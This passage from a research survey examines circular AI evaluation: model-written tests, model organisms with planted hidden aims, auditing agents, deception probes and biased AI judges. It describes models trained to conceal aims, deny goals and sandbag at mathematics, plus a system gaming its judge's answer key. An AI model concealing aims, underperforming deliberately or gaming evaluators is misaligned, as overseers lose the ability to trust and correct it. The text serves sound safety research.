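Across all the tasks and methods tested, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the improvement came from pooling questions from different models. In a pool from seven models, each model writes only about a seventh of the questions, and the other models' advantages on their own questions offset its advantage on the ones it wrote.

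Pooling cannot remove a gap that all the models share. The weighting could even make a gap worse. If only one model covers a topic, it may rank the group differently than the other models do, and the program would then take fewer of its questions.

### One model as examiner, student and marker

Some educational tests have one model write the assignments, play the students and mark their work. In *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model is at least consistent with itself. They invented 150 students, each with a level from 0 to 1 on 24 programming skills, and told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write code at exactly those levels, including the mistakes each student would make. The same model then marked the code without seeing the intended levels.

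Intended and marked levels had a correlation of 0.698 across 7,788 pairs, so the marks accounted for about half of the variation in intended levels. The marks were also 0.059 too high on average, and skills that a student was supposed to lack entirely received an average mark of about 0.20. With the scale divided into eight levels, the mark fell in the intended level only 34.8% of the time.

Agreement was strong for skills that leave an obvious trace in the code, such as checking a value before storing it (r = 0.88), but essentially absent for polymorphism (r = −0.03), a design technique that lets different kinds of object respond to the same command. Most traits that matter in alignment are probably more like polymorphism, since no single line of text shows that a reply is honest.

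Lee and colleagues attribute the high marks partly to self-preference, but their data can't distinguish this from another cause they discuss, the model's difficulty in writing bad code. If the model writes code at level 0.4 when told to write at 0.2, a fair marker will give it 0.4. A marker that was too strict by 0.2 would give the same code 0.2, so the two errors would cancel and the agreement would look perfect. People would have to mark the code to separate the errors. Poor agreement is therefore a clear warning, but good agreement doesn't show that the test would work on real students, whom the study didn't include.

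*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones on a questionnaire about using computers and mobile devices. On the computer questions, people chose the lowest answer category 21.5% of the time, while the simulated respondents chose it 0.18% of the time. A developer who saw only the simulated answers would have merged the two lowest categories and added harder questions. The human answers showed that both categories were useful and that the questionnaire needed easier questions too.

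### Questions nobody wrote

Defenders of model-written tests can point to their scale. Bloom's four benchmarks took a few days to develop and contain 19,200 conversations, far more than a small team could write by hand. A researcher can also ask a model for situations that people would rarely think of or encounter. Model-written questions are also not always easier than human-written ones. *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compared original test problems with ones written by ChatGPT and found no significant differences in scores.

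Checking individual questions catches many faults. The 2024 post found entries that contained no question, questions that appeared more than ten times, and answers labelled with hints such as "DON'T PICK THIS". It also describes limit testing, in which a model tries to give the best and then the worst possible answer to each question. If the model can't do both, the question may be confusing or mislabelled. Crowd workers had already spot-checked the 2022 set, so occasional human checks are not enough, but more thorough checks could probably remove most of these faults.

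No check of this kind can reveal a missing question. Suppose a chatbot gives in to flattery-seeking users 2% of the time in ordinary conversations and 80% of the time when the user is grieving. If the user is grieving in a tenth of real conversations, the true rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% = 9.8%. If the generator never writes about grief, the measured rate will be 2%, even if every question passes inspection, and another ten thousand questions from the same generator would give the same result. Simulated users leave similar gaps, as in PRISM-X, where only the human participants brought up abortion.

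Measures of diversity describe how varied the existing questions are, so they don't show which topics are missing. Expert review comes too late to solve this problem. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) points out that when questions are easy to generate, the generator and the automatic filters do much of the selecting before an expert sees any. An expert who approves 200 good questions may never learn which topics the generator left out or the filters removed.

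People can widen coverage by choosing the situations themselves. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 starting scenarios, and its developers draw ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Two models from different companies run the audits, and three score them. Anthropic still warns that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out each behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". The developers also drop draft scenarios that seem unlikely to be informative, sometimes after trying them on older models that misbehave more readily. This saves effort, but it could remove a scenario that every existing model handles well and a future model would not.

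## Safety methods tested on specially built models

To test a method for finding hidden aims in AI models, researchers need some models known to have such aims and others known not to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that no adequate collection exists. The paper is about strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. It illustrates the difficulty of recognising such deception with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden.

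A language model's false statement is at least as ambiguous. The model may be following a learned reflex or playing a role the prompt suggested, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen was arguably not a lie. Incidents from ordinary use are often no easier to label, because each has more possible explanations.

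Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what the flaw is. In *Pando* (2026), each model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a rule that the researchers trained into it to ten facts. The benchmark gives up some realism so that the right answer is known. *Pando* argues that failures are still informative, because a method that struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to cope with a real audit. This is the usual argument for treating a matched test as a necessary first check. The argument assumes that planted flaws are no harder to find than flaws that arise naturally.

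Research on supervision has a similar gap. Researchers cannot yet observe people overseeing systems far more capable than themselves, so they use small models in place of the human supervisors.

### Planting a flaw and searching for it

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers reproduced it. The model learned from invented documents and examples of the behaviour, and further training then discouraged it from revealing its aim. In the original experiment, four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only send it messages.

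This result is good evidence that auditors with enough access can find a hidden aim, but it comes from only one model. The successful teams could also search training data that contained documents written to plant the aim, whereas a developer auditing an ordinary model would have no such documents to find.

People who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, so later work replaced the teams with AI agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictional assistant with one of 14 flaws, such as inventing citations or flattering every user. For each flaw, some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 invented documents reporting that tests of the assistant had revealed it. Some models readily admitted their flaws, so the researchers trained every model further,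 using one of two methods, to discourage this. Combining the flaws and methods produced 56 models.

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with a model, uses any extra tool the researchers provide, and then makes ten guesses about the flaw. It succeeds if another language model judges at least one guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool. The table shows some of the results.

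| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Replies from the model after steering it towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri | 30.9% |
| A batch of replies whose opening words the tool chose | 51.6% |
| A batch of texts in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A batch of plain texts that the model continued | 58.0% |

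The agent's success depended about as much on how the researchers had built the model as on which tool it used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

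The best tool also suited the document-trained models unusually well, because it asks a model to continue plain text and these models had learned their flaws from plain text. It reached 86.6% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. A researcher who had tested only on those models would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The results may also be inflated because Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training against confession, and included the flaws in those models in the published results. On document-trained models with the weaker training, tools that read a model's internal workings raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The refinement may explain some of this difference, although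 the stronger training also made models harder to audit in general.

Every model in AuditBench has a flaw, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that also included Llama without a planted flaw. The auditor read a model's answers and could conclude that nothing was wrong. From 50 answers to direct questions, it gave an exact description of the AuditBench flaw 62% of the time. But when the prompt forbade the models to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that the flaw-free Llama had nothing wrong with it. The auditor was confused mainly by a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could fit almost any model.

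### The trace left by the training

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can leave a mark that has little to do with the planted flaw. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found this by comparing model organisms with the models they came from (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). A language model represents each word or part of a word it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran both versions of a model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the flaw. At each of the first five positions in a passage, they subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's, then averaged the differences across all the passages.

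Averaging the differences isolates whatever the training added on every passage. Suppose each difference consists of a constant shift of size 0.2 and a part of size 1 that points in a random direction for each passage. Averaged over 10,000 passages, the random parts shrink to about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, while the shift stays at 0.2.

Minder and colleagues then translated the average difference into words. One organism had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For most organisms, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words at the most revealing position were relevant to the training. The researchers also added the difference to a model's activations while it answered an unrelated question. Asked for a joke about a barista, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cake.

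An agent built on GPT-5 audited 33 organisms, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, with and without these clues. With the clues and five prompts to the model, it identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. With the clues alone, it identified the subject for 82%, and without them for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of organisms with the clues and five prompts, and for 1% without the clues.

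A method that reads activations could therefore do well on these organisms by finding the subject of the fine-tuning, which may be nearly the same as the flaw. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace in models that had gone through ordinary, broad chat training. If a real flaw arose during such training, the method would not have this advantage.

The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could predict the documents better by always leaning towards that subject. When the researchers removed the shift, the models predicted their training documents less well. Two of the three models they tested this on also predicted ordinary text better, as one would expect if the shift was overfitting rather than useful knowledge.

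This suggested mixing ordinary text into the training as a remedy. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents about the false fact and added up to 80,000 unrelated passages. Adding just 4,000 passages reduced the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the broad subject. But the models also believed the false facts less firmly, especially the smallest Llama, so detection may have dropped partly because the flaw was weaker rather than more realistic.

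In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small model organisms with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military. They adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They used seven training methods, some with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in and some with none. One test used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four, so it is not a dependable way to make organisms realistic.

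The training method had a larger effect. Most organisms receive their flaw in a separate round of training after the model is finished. Szablewski and colleagues also tried rewriting part of the data for a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident. The oracle's accuracy averaged 10.8% on these organisms and about 41% across all the trained organisms. The quirks were the same and about equally strong, so this is the clearest evidence that the usual way of building organisms inflates detection rates. Its main weakness is that the models had only about a billion parameters. A preference for Italian food also may not leave the same kind of trace as an intention to deceive.

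The way a model is built can also make its flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training had damaged the models from *Pando*. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and a model trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no" might give no explanation when asked for one. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, using the same hidden rules. The rules became easier to find with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words, in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. This weakens *Pando*'s argument from failure, since a tool that fails on a damaged model may still work on a healthy one.

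The same pattern appeared in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, where the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. But in the organisms Wang and colleagues built with biases in medical reasoning, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. Racial bias was easier to see in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, while gender bias was harder to see in models that had kept more of their chat quality. These are all correlations, so something other than the damage could be responsible.

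The medical organisms also left almost none of the trace that Minder and colleagues found. They were trained only on which multiple-choice answer to pick, so they had no long documents on one subject to overfit. Mixing in chat data made their written reasoning look less like the original model's in all six comparisons, and Wang and colleagues advise against it without another reason to do it. The 2025 advice was to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. The advice probably differs because the organisms were different, and a researcher would have to check for both the trace and the change in written reasoning.

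Many of these tools also depend on the original model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally did better with it, but the developer of a new model may have no earlier version known to be free of the flaw. Shenoy and colleagues tested how much this matters for a detector that learns directly from organisms. They trained a small add-on, called an introspection adapter, on about 600 organisms with known flaws. Attaching it to a model is meant to make the model describe its own unusual behaviour. With the adapter, an agent identified 59% of the flaws in AuditBench. The next-best tool in their comparison scored 53%, though Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own tool.

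The adapter's training organisms and the AuditBench models all came from Llama 3.3 70B, and all got their flaws through fine-tuning. To test the method on flaws that were there from the start, Shenoy and colleagues took a model that already had an AuditBench flaw and trained a new adapter on that model's descendants, without ever teaching the adapter about the flaw. Models described the two flaws tested in 8% and 10% of answers, less than half the rates of 22% and 26% when the flaw was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, the rate was zero.

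The adapter also revealed individual habits more easily than the hidden aim behind them. It revealed 16 of the 52 habits planted in the reproduction of Marks and colleagues' model, while the model alone revealed 2. The adapter never revealed that the purpose of the habits was to win high scores from reward models.

### Flaws that nobody planted for a test

In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers recorded the activations for a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two gave them a direction, and the probe measured how far the activations lay along that direction when the model responded to other prompts. The probes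 worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods.

The researchers found that such a simple method could work because the training had made the trigger's presence unusually prominent in the activations. Whether the same would be true of deception that arose naturally was, they said, an important open question. Smith and colleagues went further and asked whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone, since it might only be carrying out a conditioned reflex.

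A partial answer comes from language models that Chinese developers have trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects or make false statements about them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests to test two Qwen3 models (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). The models often answered falsely but sometimes gave the correct facts, so they had evidently learned them.

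Some methods that had succeeded on planted flaws failed on the Qwen3 models. Having a model write the user's next message had helped reveal the aim of Marks and colleagues' model and was among the best tools in AuditBench, but on the Qwen3 models it produced less honest text than simply asking the question. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can interpret, had also helped Marks and colleagues' teams, but they revealed little about the censored facts.

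Lie detection carried over better. Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models judged this almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship. Probes were about as good for the smaller model and somewhat worse for the larger one. The researchers had trained the probes on pairs of examples about unrelated subjects. Both examples in a pair contained the same statement, but the instructions asked for accurate information in one and inaccurate information in the other.

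Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got stronger results on the same 90 questions with probes trained on about 163,000 transcripts. They report the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random false answer higher than a random honest one, so guessing would give 50%. All their probes scored at least 98% on every model except the smallest of the six. They also tested probes on eight organisms that denied having a planted goal. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of these organisms, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for one.

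These probes therefore did no better on planted flaws than on unplanted ones, which counts against the idea that planting always inflates results. The political test was easier in one respect, because it included only answers that an AI judge had rated either extremely deceptive or fully truthful. The probes also look for signs that a model is saying something it believes to be false, so traces of the subject it was trained on help them less.

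The organism with an AUC of 63% had learned to underperform at mathematics and deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe worked and that the model may not have believed it had this goal. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUC rose to 93%, which supports their explanation. But if researchers can attribute a method's failure to the organism, they no longer have an independent answer to check the method against. Smith and colleagues had warned that checking whether training has instilled a belief is about as hard as checking what any other model believes.

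Political censorship is also an easy case in some ways, because the developers trained it in deliberately and anyone familiar with Chinese politics can guess which questions to ask. If an aim arose by accident, investigators would not know in advance which topics to ask about.

### Small models as stand-in supervisors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed weak-to-strong generalisation as a way to study the supervision of systems more capable than people. A small model plays the human supervisor and labels a set of questions, with some mistakes, and a much larger model learns from those labels. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, they found that models at the level of GPT-4 could learn from supervisors at the level of GPT-2 and do better than those supervisors on several language tasks. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger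 model recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment differs from the real problem. One is that a large model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may easily predict and copy human errors, while a small model's errors may have no pattern it can learn. Suppose that two supervisors each mislabel 20% of answers and the ceiling is 100%. If the first supervisor's mistakes have no pattern, the student may learn the correct rule and recover the whole gap. If the second's all consist of approving flattering answers, the student can learn to approve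 them too and recover none of it. Matching a small model's accuracy to a person's would therefore not be enough to make it a good substitute.

The other difference is that the large model was trained on text in which people do the test tasks well, with correct reasoning about subjects such as grammar and science. The supervisor's labels may only need to bring out this existing ability. No such human examples exist for tasks beyond human ability. Both differences could make the method look better in the experiment than it would be in use.

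Later studies confirm that the kind of error matters, though they still use models as supervisors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models can overfit to their supervisors' wrong labels. Discarding doubtful labels can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the strong model weaker on hard ones. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and with it some models recovered up to 100% of the gap in mathematics. That gap could be measured because mathematics problems have correct answers, but nobody could compute it for tasks that people can't evaluate.

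*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the test less closely matched in a different way, by having supervisors label data unlike the data they learned from. Its method trains the student on several weak supervisors and adjusts the weight given to each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which it was. The method needs supervisors that make different mistakes. If the supervisors were people who shared a blind spot, there would be no better one for the student to give more weight to.

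Tests of debate have compared stand-ins with people more directly. In a debate, two capable models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Using the AI judges as stand-ins would therefore have underestimated people's accuracy but given the right figure for the benefit of debate, 28 percentage points. However, the human judges were weaker than the debaters only because they hadn't read the story. A person who has all the information and still can't follow the argument may respond to debate quite differently.

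## Independent generators, human labels and statistical correction

Researchers who suspect that a test is circular can replace the shared part with something independent, or measure its effect on the score and subtract it.

### Crossing generators with methods

A crossed test runs several methods on data from several generators, including each method's own. Suppose agent A learned from simulated users built on one language model and agent B from simulated users built on another. These are invented success rates:

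| Agent | A's simulated users | B's simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% |
| B | 72% | 73% |

Each agent scores higher than the other with its own simulated users, A by 8 points and B by 5. A paper that reported only the left column would show an 8-point improvement. If both agents gain the same advantage from being tested with their own users, that advantage is (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 points, and A's lead without it is (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 points. Testing both agents with a third simulator, unrelated to either, would help check this estimate.

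*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a real table of this kind. Its researchers trained a small Qwen model as a shop's customer-service agent, once with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b playing the customer and once with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes the pattern disappeared, and both agents scored 44.1 with the larger customer. Each agent was trained only once, and each result comes from 34 tasks attempted three times. The standard error of a difference is therefore about 7 points if the attempts are independent, so the early pattern could be chance.

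*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants (2026)* found that assistants trained with a prompted language model as the user were competitive only with that same simulated user. An assistant trained with a model fine-tuned to imitate users earned the highest reward with every simulator, including those not used in its training. Testing each assistant only with the simulator used to train it would have hidden this difference.

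*MIMESIS* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 with a specially trained simulator as the agents' training partner and then tested the agents with nine different models playing the user. The average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5, and scores rose with each of the nine, so the gain is hard to attribute to one simulator's quirks.

Changing the simulator can also shift the results of a single system. *SimRec* (2026) presents a system that questions shoppers and recommends products. Replacing Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi-K2.6 as the simulated shopper raised one of three performance measures by 0.8 points and lowered the other two by 1.0 and 1.7. Replacing it with GLM-5.1 improved all three. The researchers conclude that the choice of simulator can substantially affect performance. A paper that claims a gain of a point or two therefore needs to show that it holds with more than one simulator.

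Crossing generators, like using an independent forward model, tests only the assumptions on which the generators differ. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots handle people's emotions, used simulators built on Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each simulator gave the model it was built on a higher score than the other simulator did. With those two models removed, the simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Their correlations with a human ranking were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70. Two models that both simulators had placed in the middle came first and second in the human ranking, so the simulators agreed partly because they made the same mistakes.

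Several simulators can also err in the same direction. *AutoSim* (2026) compared search results for real users' queries with results for simulated users' queries. On one collection of conversations, the search system scored 0.02 out of 1 with real users and 0.15 with a standard prompted simulator. A team that relied on this simulator and required a score of at least 0.05 would have released a system that missed that threshold with real users. Asking the simulator for terse queries still left an overestimate of 0.087, so averaging over both prompts would not have removed the bias. A simulator with retrained weights came much closer, at 0.03. On an easier collection, none of the simulators had a detectable bias.

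### Judges from other families

A team can also exclude judges that wrote or labelled the system's training data, and any models related to those judges. In the preference leakage experiments, judges were less biased when they were less closely related to the model that generated the training data. But models from different companies make similar mistakes, so a judge from another company may not be independent.

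Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity. They started from an existing index:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the index is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the index to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers.

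Nine judges then marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The experiment doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities.

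*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, on one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect, with the errors of more accurate models matching more often. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. A stronger judge may therefore share more errors with the system a team wants to test.

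Related models can also be hard to identify. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking them.

Other measurements give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs.

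A panel of judges is thus worth fewer votes than it has members. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, then

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

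Newer judges are more accurate but no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together count as only 1.4 independent judges. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google models. It was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open one. Adding five small judges to the six large ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

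Shared errors distort a comparison only if they affect one system more than the other. If all judges overrate long answers and the new method makes answers longer, every judge will favour the new method, whichever company made the judge. Excluding judges from the same model family as the system being tested removes that family's favouritism towards its own models but leaves the biases that all families share.

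Exclusion may also reduce accuracy, because a team that rules out the strongest model's family may have to use a weaker judge. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found that models that write better answers also tend to be better judges, with a rank correlation of 0.97 over 15 models on one set of prompts. However, the study used GPT-4o to determine both which models wrote well and which judged well, so part of the correlation may reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

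### Correcting a judge with human labels

A team without human labels might try to remove a judge's bias through instructions. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told judges to ignore citations and source labels. Without such an instruction, one judge preferred the worse answer in up to 50.5% of cases when that answer carried citations, and the strictest instruction cut this to zero. But the strict instructions also made judges declare ties between answers that people could tell apart. Declaring more ties can lower a judge's bias while making it less able to detect small improvements.

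Verdicts alone also can't show how much bias there is to remove. If a judge prefers system A 60% of the time, A may be better or the judge may be biased towards it, and the verdicts would look the same. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a cheap judge with a bias correction against a leading judge. The cheap judge found a given share of the best items in a ranking for less money, but only the leading judge found all of them.

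Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for any study that combines a few real measurements with many machine predictions. It needs no assumptions about how the machine makes its predictions.

Suppose a judge approves 72% of a chatbot's 10,000 replies. People label a random 400 of them, with these results:

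| | People approve | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 236 | 52 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 104 |

The judge wrongly approved 52 replies, or 13%, and wrongly rejected 8, or 2%. Its approval rate is therefore 11 points too high, and the corrected rate is 72 − 11 = 61%.

People also approved 61% of the 400 replies, so the labels alone would have given the same answer, but adding the judge makes the estimate more precise. If the random 400 had happened to include too many easy replies, people might have approved 64% of them and the judge 75%. The labels alone would then give 64%. The judge's error would still be 11 points, and subtracting that from its 72% on the full set would give 61%.

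The uncertainty has two sources, the judge's average on the N unlabelled replies and the estimate of its error on the n labelled ones:

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − people)/n

Here the variance is 0.2016/9,600 + 0.1379/400 = 0.000366, which gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The 400 labels alone give a standard error of 2.4 points. A team would need about 650 labels to reach 1.9 points without the judge.

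The formula can do worse than the labels alone if the judge is very poor. A common refinement weights the judge's verdicts by how closely they follow people's. In this example the best weight is about 0.72, which makes the estimate from 400 labels as precise as one from about 730 labels alone. With the best weight, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to people's doesn't make the estimate any worse than using the labels alone. In practice, the team has to estimate the weight from the same few labels.

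This method works even with a related judge. If the judge approves bad replies because they resemble its own writing, those replies appear among the 52, and the correction subtracts them. Contextual calibration, which reduced GPT-4's favouritism in the leakage experiments, also relies on labelled comparisons.

The correction applies only to the system and the questions for which humans provided labels. If the judge overrates the old chatbot by 11 points and the new one by 15, reusing the old correction leaves the new chatbot's score 4 points too high. If a language model wrote all 10,000 prompts, the correction also doesn't cover the kinds of prompt that the model never writes.

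Most papers compare two systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the correction to the difference between two systems' scores on the same input. With many unlabelled inputs, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in the judge's scores. A correlation of 0.6 therefore saves about 36% of the labels. A judge that adds the same bonus to every answer from one system doesn't lower this correlation, so even a strongly biased judge can be useful.

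### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such savings are small for the best models. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested model succeeds, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many AI verdicts it uses.

The chatbot above doesn't meet that condition, because the judge agreed with people on 85% of replies and the chatbot succeeded on only 61%. Now suppose that people approve 90% of a better chatbot's replies and the judge still agrees with them 85% of the time:

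| Per 100 replies | People approve | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 80 | 5 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 5 |

The judge rejects 15 replies, of which only 5 are real failures, and misses 5 other failures. Its verdicts have a correlation of only about 0.33 with people's. The judge can therefore increase the value of the labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.33²) = 1.12, which would make 400 labels as useful as about 450. The judge agrees with people as often as before, but it is much less useful because failures are now rarer than its mistakes.

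Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate does not rule out a large bias. At 85% agreement, the judge's average could be up to 15 points too high or too low if all its mistakes go in the same direction. A judge that is worse than every model it marks can also reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every tested model gets right everything the judge gets right. The judge then marks all the models' other correct answers wrong, so more accurate models get lower scores.

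The limit covers scores with two outcomes, such as safe or unsafe, and labels on a random sample. Dorner and colleagues extended it to judges that report probabilities, for prediction-powered inference in particular. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum rises from two to four. Judging may be much easier when it means checking whether a reply contains a working poison recipe, but probably not when it means deciding whether a more capable model's argument is honest.

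In their experiments, the gain stayed below two except when strong judges graded much weaker models. The gain sometimes came close to two when GPT-4 judged chatbot answers. It was often much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

Later work has looked for savings outside these conditions and has not overturned the proof. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes collecting AI ratings for every output and more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. This sampling is not uniform, but Dorner and colleagues had already tested one form of unequal sampling and found that adding a judge rarely more than doubled the value of the labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. These limits can make up for missing labels if they are correct, but the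 judge's error rates may fall outside them on a new system.

Halving the number of labels still saves a lot of money for a team that pays experts by the hour. But a team can't cut 2,000 labels to 50 by adding a judge no better than the system it is testing.

### Hidden tests and repeated checks

Keeping the questions, judge prompts and human labels secret makes it harder for developers to fit a system to the evaluation. Secrecy can prevent results like the near-perfect scores of a search system that had access to its judge's prompts and answer key. But a secret test is still matched to the training data if the same generator produced both.

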